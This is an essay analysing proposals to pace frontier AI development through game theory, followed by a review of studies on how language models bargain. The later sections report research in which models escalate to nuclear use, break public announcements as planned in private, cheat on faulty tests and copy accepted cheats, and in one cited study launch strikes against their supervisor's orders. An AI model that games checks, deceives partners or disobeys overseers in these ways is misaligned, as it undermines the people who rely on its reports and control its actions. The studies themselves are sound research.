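In June, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow or temporarily pause frontier AI together, as Quartz (2026) reported. Part of their evidence was that Anthropic's engineers were shipping, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. In *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, Stokel-Walker (2026) described the proposal as a call for AI companies, including Anthropic, to prepare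 for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors.

Anthropic said it would expect to pause if others verifiably did, which is what a company in an assurance game would say. But Fortune (2026) quotes it as requiring agreement among "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries", all on the same terms. A single rival, such as OpenAI, could therefore not have triggered the promise by slowing down alone.

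In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wanted the world to be able to slow down, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. Their signatures did not bind their employers.

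The statement may have mattered most by creating common knowledge, which is why John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed. A researcher at OpenAI who wanted to slow down might already have suspected that people at Google felt the same. After July, each could see signers from the other company on a public list, and knew that the other could see it too. In an assurance game, this can raise each side's estimate of *p*.

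It did not show, though, that the companies were in an assurance game. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that no one was willing to stop unilaterally, but that would also be true in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The employees could have said more about what their companies would do if the others stopped first.

### Amodei's three steps

In January Amodei argued that even a substantial slowdown was untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. By 12 September he had changed his mind, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face had alarmed him because its agents had sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could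 take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He also explained why he had seen little point in slowing down in 2023. Models then had little ability to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers could not have learned much about preventing such behavior by studying them. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, slowing down together has become more valuable and racing alone more dangerous. These changes in the payoffs can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into an assurance game.

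Amodei proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

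Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. This was a better first step than the promise in June, which depended on several companies in several countries agreeing at once. A company risks little by letting evaluators in, and their reports would make its later promises easier to believe.

According to Parekh, Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all said yes within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI developers use, disagreed, and Washington then called the whole thing a hoax. Companies in an assurance game would be expected to give such quick support, but so would a company that hoped its rivals would slow down while it raced. An endorsement doesn't show which kind of company gave it, because it sets no date or limit and provides for no inspection.

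### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and senior figures from six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its text, most of which appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), commits each company to four layers of controls:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
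- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

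None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. That probably explains why Huang, who had opposed Amodei's plan two weeks earlier, could sign. The promises are also unconditional, so a company has no assurance that the others will hold back if it does. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

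Outside auditors could still help with a later slowdown, and regular meetings would give the companies a place to discuss one. But under the accord the auditors assess whether a company's controls work, not how quickly its models are improving. They report to the company's board, so rivals might not learn what they found. The internal checks may also be weak. Basu notes that on the day of the signing the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

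Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay might relieve some of the investor pressure to move fast. But the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at the same time from private investors, who would presumably also want a return.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay with an outline for legislation. He still thought that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". His proposals, as Parekh summarises them, would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

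- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, not just before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government or licensed testers could block a model's release or its further training.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
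- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period is meant to stop AI progress from speeding itself up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next generation of models takes 120 days to develop, and that each later generation takes half as long as the one before because better models do the research. Six generations would take 236 days, and the last would take less than four. If the company had to wait 75 days after each generation, the midpoint of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, the six would take 686 days. With the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted, they would take 320.

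A fixed wait therefore matters more as research gets faster. A 14-day wait would lengthen the first generation by only 12 per cent, but would make the last take nearly five times as long. This partly answers Häggström, who thinks 14 days is far too short. The wait doesn't help much if the most dangerous step is the next one, and the example overstates the delay if researchers can make good progress with the previous model while they wait.

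Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time. Staff may use a new model for safety and security work immediately, so someone has to decide which research is meant to make models safer and which is meant to make them more capable. The law would also need to define "significantly more capable", or a company could avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements.

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks applies to pre-training, the first stage of training its next model. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, pre-training will start in January instead of November, or later if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Amodei said the delay, unlike the company's earlier halt in training, was not a response to any incident.

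The company used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Parekh, it had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving over 100 more, including several of its most senior capabilities researchers. These reassignments may slow the company down more than the 14-day wait does.

American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay is substantial and is better evidence of willingness to slow down than an endorsement. But a company that planned to race later could also accept a six-week delay if this persuaded its rivals to stop for longer. Amodei describes the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

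### How rivals could check

Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. They would check whether a company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, and would report incidents. They would also examine how the company trained its models, since testing a finished model can miss problems in its training. The arrangement is modeled on banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic agreed in October to assessment by METR.

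An evaluator could check the 14-day wait by looking at who had used a new model in its first two weeks and for what. The evaluator would only have to tell rivals whether the company had kept its promise, without revealing anything about the research. This could avoid the kind of redactions that weakened METR's public report on Anthropic. If the same evaluators also worked at OpenAI and Google, each company could get a comparable answer about the others.

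But an evaluator who watches one project may not know about another on different chips. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, want companies to account for all their computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how this would work:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, recording details such as how many chip-hours it used, who ran it, which model and data it involved, and whether the results feed into training.
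2. It converts the hours on different kinds of chip into a common unit.
3. AI classifiers and human reviewers separate the jobs that help make models more capable from those that do not. A job that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work.
4. The company publishes the share of its computing power that goes to each use, and an independent auditor verifies the figures.

Larsen and Dean argue that nearly every plan to slow down needs something like a complete account of each company's chips. A company can slow down only by putting fewer resources, such as chips or labour, into AI development or by accepting a safeguard that makes it less efficient. In either case, it could follow the rule on some of its chips and hide what it does with the rest. A complete account makes this harder.

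The second part of their proposal is to limit the share of computing power that a company uses for capabilities research. In one of their illustrations, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research and 19 per cent to serve customers. After a large reallocation, those shares become 19 and 51 per cent, and more goes to safety research and detecting misuse. Their proposed cap on capabilities research is lower still, at 15 per cent.

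A company that slows down by moving chips to customers, instead of switching them off, earns revenue from them. It therefore loses less if its rival keeps racing and gains more if they both slow down, and each of these makes slowing down more attractive. No particular percentage stands out as a natural stopping place, but if companies publish verified figures, they can at least see how close their rivals are to the agreed percentage.

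Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by a year. They are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to set up a more durable regime.

A cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities research also becomes looser as a company grows. Cutting that share from 64 to 15 per cent initially reduces the research by about three quarters. But if the company acquired four times as many chips, it would do almost as much capabilities research as before. A longer delay would need a cap that fell over time or a limit on the total computing power used for this research.

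### Would the slowdown just suit the leaders?

Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because a common speed limit would make it harder for anyone to overtake the leading companies, and those companies could save money on training while selling more of their existing models.

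Some details of Amodei's proposal are the opposite of what a company would probably ask for if it mainly wanted to protect itself. The rules would apply only near the frontier, so smaller companies could catch up freely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also notes that Amodei wants American states to remain free, in most areas, to pass stricter laws than the federal government. A company that complied with the new rules could still be sued for harm it had carelessly caused.

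Mowshowitz supports those provisions but objects to Anthropic's wider strategy of a "race to the top", in which it stays near the front and shows its rivals that responsible practices can succeed. The strategy encourages rivals to copy Anthropic's safety practices, but also to race towards superintelligence. He thinks even the best of these practices are inadequate, and that Anthropic only sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing.

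In Schelling's theory, an agreement that nobody can enforce lasts only if each side gains by keeping it. The companies' self-interest is therefore no objection to a slowdown, and it would be more worrying if they had nothing to gain. The public still has reason to ask whether the terms also reduce the danger. Companies could profit from a verified cap on capabilities research that slows the work people fear, but they could profit just as much from a safety standard they write themselves that doesn't slow it.

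### Why wait for the government?

Sacks challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, arguing that if they believe the race is so dangerous, they should not need a law to make them stop. The simplest reply is that a company that slows down alone gets 1 in the table, the worst result in either game.

That is a good reply for one company whose rivals are determined to race, but a weaker one for several companies whose leaders have all said they want to slow down. If they are in an assurance game and believe each other, they could start slowing down. Amodei says they haven't because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support. This may prevent the companies from agreeing to hold back their models, but it does not obviously prevent each from admitting evaluators or publishing how it uses its chips.

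Schulman said in July that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, even before the government gets involved. Larsen and Dean add that if companies build and test a disclosure system now, legislators can write a workable law faster. Sacks is therefore right that the companies could do much more of the preparation themselves.

A government could still punish companies that race, which the companies cannot do themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a penalty of 2 for racing would reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, less than the 3 from slowing down together. It would also reduce the value of racing when a rival also races from 2 to 0, less than the 1 from slowing down alone. Each company would then do better to slow down, whatever it expected the others to do. So the companies need a law most if they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and an outsider cannot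 easily tell whether they are.

### How much time does the American lead buy?

An American law would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so in his view democracies can slow down on their own only as far as their lead allows. He estimates that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months.

If democracies slow down alone, the most time they can gain is the length of their lead. Suppose the lead is nine months and American companies halve their rate of progress while China continues at full speed. China catches up after 18 months. By then the Americans have made nine months' worth of progress, so they have gained nine months for safety work. If they slow down less sharply, the lead lasts longer, but they still gain only nine months before China catches up.

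That is less than the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk, except at the very top of his range. If only American companies adopted Larsen and Dean's 15 per cent cap and it delayed them by a year, the delay would use up the whole lead or more. This explains why Amodei combines pacing with tighter controls on exports of AI technology to China. In the example, if the controls held China to three quarters of its present speed, the lead would last 36 months and the Americans would gain 18.

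The arithmetic holds only if China's progress does not depend on America's. If Chinese companies learn a lot from American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the lead would last longer. The limit also matters less to someone who doubts that a short Chinese lead would be decisive. Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of losing control more seriously than Amodei does, agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

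Export controls may also make an agreement with China harder to reach. From Beijing's point of view, the United States is proposing that both countries slow down while China stays behind. China might accept if it feared losing control of AI as much as Amodei does, since it would then gain from a slower race even in second place. Otherwise it has little reason to accept unless the United States offers something in return, such as relaxing some controls once inspectors have verified a slowdown.

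So far the US and Chinese governments have only talked about accidents. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither side would learn from it how fast the other is developing AI.

### What nobody has agreed

No law or joint agreement yet sets a common pace for AI development. Amodei would make companies wait between generations of models, Larsen and Dean would limit computing power, and the White House accord requires neither. The companies also have no shared definition of capabilities research and have not settled whether evaluators may tell one company that another has broken a commitment.

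The rivals would also need to decide how to respond to a breach. One mistake could end the slowdown if everyone went back to racing after a single violation, but the promise would no longer be conditional if nobody reacted. If it found out in time, an AI company could shorten its next waiting period to match its rival's, just as Schelling's donors could withhold the next payment.

The companies have not agreed on how a slowdown would end. Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether its safety work has gone well enough to start training the next model. In a joint slowdown, each company would have to worry that another might decide before it did that its safety work was good enough to start training again.

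## Do today's AI models bargain as the theory says?

Researchers have begun to test how real language models bargain. Unlike the imaginary AIs in a commitment race, which calculate perfectly, these models learned about bargaining from human writing, including a great deal of Cold War strategy. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

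### Twenty-one nuclear crises

One state had better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for rare minerals and a fear of surprise attack. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, declared what it intended to do (its signal) and then chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

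Each side could see its rival's signals and actions from the last five turns, and the worst deceptions stayed visible longer. Nuclear moves carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that raised the action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew the increase was unintended.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with explicit reasoning about commitment | 85% | 62% | 71% |
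| References to credibility per game | 9.2 | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| Turns on which it treated unpredictability as a strategy | 14% | 0% | 29% |
| Actions that matched its signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Claude usually did what it had announced when little was at stake. When it took stronger action, it went further than it had signaled more often than not, and its opponents didn't adjust even though they could see the pattern in the record. Schelling thought a bargainer could sometimes profit from seeming irrational. Gemini tried this, writing "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait," but it won only a third of its games.

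GPT-5.2 became known for restraint, and its opponents exploited this in games without a deadline. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time. In one of these games, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's failure to act on a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won.

Threats seldom worked. The models made 285 clear conditional threats, and the rival de-escalated on the next turn after only 27 per cent of them. Payne concludes that threats brought counter-escalation more often than compliance. In roughly 650 choices, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Their mildest move was to return their forces to where they had started.

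The nuclear taboo did not hold the models back either. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of games. All-out nuclear war happened only three times. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, while accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it after it had chosen lower levels of escalation. The models seemed to draw the line at total destruction, whereas governments since 1945 have drawn it at any nuclear use.

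### What the rules rewarded

The rules explain some of this. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession would therefore lose territory unless its rival conceded as much. A threat to destroy cities had its full effect on territory only once either side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both a reason to use one. Mutual destruction ended the game only if both chose all-out war on the same turn. If both states escalated, they would lose much of their forces but one could still win, whereas a crash in Chicken is the worst result for both players.

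The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, backing down would cause allies to defect, and in another, the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". In a third, the models were told that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason but that "all options must be considered". One state's leader was described as unpredictable and dramatic, so a model in that role was partly following its instructions when it feigned madness. Payne replies that models given identical instructions behaved very differently. That is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show how much any of them would escalate under neutral instructions.

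The games also left out commitment in Schelling's sense. Neither side could give up its own options, and each saw the other's signal only after both had acted. In a game of chicken, locking the steering wheel helps a driver only if the other driver finds out in time to swerve. The figures for commitment reasoning are based on what the models wrote, and a model trained on Schelling's work could write such reasoning without using it to decide.

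There is little evidence for Payne's claim that mutual credibility sped up conflict. Claude's two copies were highly credible to each other in their single game, which ended in seven turns. GPT-5.2's two copies were also highly credible to each other in their single game, but they played all 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon.

The evidence that deadlines matter is somewhat stronger. GPT-5.2 lost all three of its games against Claude without a deadline and won all three with one. If its three wins had fallen at random among the six games, all three would have been in the games with deadlines one time in 20. But those games used different scenarios, two of which threatened the state's survival, so the deadlines may not have caused the wins.

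League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result from a similar crisis. Their AI players avoided war over a disputed border, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the objective given to the players matters more than the model, whereas Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, two analysts they quote, blame training texts full of coercion and deterrence theory. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is right. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, which may have affected the result.

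Other simulations have also produced escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models, in which some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. But Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame played by language models should inform policy without an auditable case that it is safe to rely on. This caution seems right for Payne's tournament, because twenty-one games can show that models are capable of this behaviour but not how often it would occur in a real crisis, and the companies have since released newer models.

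### Do models find the same focal points?

Simpler games can test Schelling's ideas one at a time. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 Americans and 16 language models to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. Some only had to give a valid answer, some would win a reward for matching an unseen partner, and the rest would win one for giving a different answer from their partner's. The table shows how often two people, or two separate runs of the same model, gave the same answer.

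| | People | Same model |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 14% | 58% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% |

The first row measures habit, and the change from it measures the response to the incentive. When asked for any positive number, the models gave 1 about 6 per cent of the time. That rose to 79 per cent when they had to match a partner, presumably because 1 stands out as the first number. Similarly, most of Schelling's subjects in the parachutist puzzle chose a place that was the only one of its kind on the map. But Gemma 3, a small model from Google, agreed with itself in 92 or 93 per cent of cases whatever the reward, so the incentive seems to have had no effect on it.

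Different models also agreed with each other more often than people did, but less often than copies of one model. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy, or a person, changed what it wrote about the partner but had little effect on its answers. Schelling's bargainers choose by thinking about what the other side expects, so this is a reason to doubt that the models' written reasoning guided their answers.

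Whether models and people share focal points depends on the question. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models two sets of questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The main group of models coordinated about as well as people on the Amsterdam set but clearly worse on the Nottingham set, where they tended to pick whatever was central while people used other cues. More reasoning did not help. One model wrote increasingly elaborate arguments and then picked the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. Asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans brought the models up to the human level or above.

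Aharon and colleagues also tried a game with some conflict of interest. Two players divide discs on a board without talking, and both incur a penalty for any disc they assign differently. Against students' recorded choices, an open model from OpenAI did about as well as a simple rule that gives each disc to the nearer player. So at least one model could use a focal point despite a partial conflict of interest.

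### Do they keep their word?

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced publicly what it would do, and then acted. Agents gave up nothing by making an announcement and did not have to follow it. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

How often a model broke its word depended mostly on the game. In a five-player assurance game, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, Claude kept all 1,000 of its announcements and GPT-5.2 broke only 15 per cent. In a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where five diners split a bill and each gains by ordering the expensive meal, GPT-5.2 broke 97 per cent. This is roughly what the theory predicts when announcements don't themselves affect anyone's reward, because players have a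 reason to honour them only where their interests agree.

Llama broke 98 per cent of its announcements in the dinner game too, but it did so by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. As a result, the Llama agents were all better off than the GPT-5.2 agents. It is unclear why an agent would promise to behave worse than it intended to.

When the models broke their announcements, they had usually planned to. In the games with the most deception, more than 90 per cent of the breaches were already in the model's private plan. Experience sometimes made the models more honest. In the dinner game, every Claude agent broke its word in the first round, but only 6 per cent did in the second. But in a game where one player must accept a loss to save the whole group, GPT-5.2 broke its word more often as it saw others volunteer.

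When Shi and colleagues put different models in the same game, some treated announcements as binding and others treated them as empty talk. This led to gaps in their winnings that appeared in the first round and were still there in the tenth. Models can also behave differently from people. In the trust games of *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), older models repaid trust differently than people did, and the difference was larger when the game was repeated than when it was played once.

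### How one accepted cheat spreads

Schelling thought a single nuclear explosion could destroy a long record of restraint. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how a single breach changes behaviour among AI agents. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and told agents to report the problem if they could not complete the task.

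Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record showed a cheat that the system had accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent when the record held only honest work. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying only from 96 to 68 per cent. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, a third of the agents who saw one still copied it.

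When an honest agent gave a warning before the system had ruled on the first cheat, 20 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 82 per cent when the warning came after the system had accepted the cheat. Cheating also spread when the system had not officially accepted it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

This differs from the precedent against using nuclear weapons, which governments hesitate to break because they fear retaliation. Vaid's agents lost nothing when a teammate cheated. They seem to have learned from the record both how to cheat and what the system would tolerate. So if AI agents working together had to observe a red line, one tolerated breach could spread through the whole team before any person noticed.

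The effect has limits. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. But the figure fell to 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so nobody knows whether other kinds of breach spread as fast.

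### Which of Schelling's assumptions fit?

Schelling's bargainers are the same people, or at least the same governments, from one day to the next. A language model has that continuity mainly within one conversation. The fresh agents in Vaid's experiment were the same model as the ones they replaced, but they largely lost the habit. GPT-5.2 was cautious in one set of scenarios and ruthless in another. Companies also replace their models every few months, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that cooperation varies between providers and between generations. A rival who has studied one version may therefore know little about how the next will bargain.

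The theory's claims about reputation apply to AI models only when someone gives the models a way to build a reputation. Payne's models judged each other's honesty from a record that the simulation showed them. Opponents rated GPT-5.2's resolve as highly credible more often once it began to act on its threats. But nothing carried over from one game to the next, so a model had no reason to protect its reputation on the last turn. The companies that sell the models do have reputations, and they could give an AI negotiator a permanent public record if they wanted others to believe its promises.

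Today's models fit Schelling's theory least well on fear of loss. His threat that leaves something to chance works because people fear the outcome, as someone in a rocking boat fears drowning. A model in a simulation can lose only what its instructions define as a loss. Payne's instructions stressed keeping territory and not looking weak, and the models risked nuclear war to do both. Human players in wargames are also in no danger, and League and Dawson note that games bias people towards action too. But those players would be afraid in a real crisis, and there is little reason to expect that a model would be.

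The theory's point about shared culture fits today's models best, at least between copies of one model, which find focal points far more reliably than people do. The Nottingham questions showed that a model can know the same texts as people and still not always share their focal points. Language may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all of Payne's games were in English, and asks whether the associations of another language, such as Japanese, could strengthen a model's restraint.

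Similarity can also be a disadvantage. In Chicken and in commitment races, disaster happens when both players commit. People were much better than models at choosing differently from a partner when the game rewarded it. If this carries over to bargaining, two copies of one model could easily agree on a line where both should stop, but they might also both decide to commit first.

### A test that separates strategy from imitation

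A model that writes about burning its bridges may understand why the tactic works, or may just be imitating texts in which people do this. Ballestero and colleagues distinguished habit from strategy by changing only the incentive, and researchers could test commitment the same way.

Suppose two players must divide 10, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more. Each would normally ask for 5. Before they choose, one of them may pay 1 to lock its demand at 8. Whether this is worth doing depends on what the other player knows:

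| What the other player knows | Its best demand | Result for the player who pays for the lock |
|---|---|---|
| It sees the lock, which is permanent | 2 | 7 |
| It does not see the lock | 5 | −1 |
| It sees the lock, but knows that the owner can undo it | 5 | 4 at most |

Without the lock, the player gets 5. A model that can reason about commitment should therefore pay for the lock only in the first case, and should give way only in that case when it plays the other side. A model that imitates strategic texts would probably pay about equally often in all three cases, as long as the story sounded like a crisis between generals. The researchers should also tell the story in unfamiliar terms, with no armies or cars, and change the numbers so that a remembered answer would be wrong. They should include rivals that never give way, against whom the lock is a waste of money.

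Researchers should judge the result by what the models choose, because the models' written reasons are unreliable. They could also examine the internal activity of a model whose weights are public. Vaid trained a detector on the internal activity of a small open model to recognise when the instructions permitted cheating, and found that an accepted cheat in the record produced part of the same signal. A similar detector might show whether a model that pays for the lock represents what its rival can see.

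A model could pass the test because it learned the general principle from books about strategy. That would still count as strategic commitment, since many people learned the principle from Schelling. But researchers would have to repeat the test with deadlines and with each new version of the model, because GPT-5.2 also looked predictable until the conditions changed.
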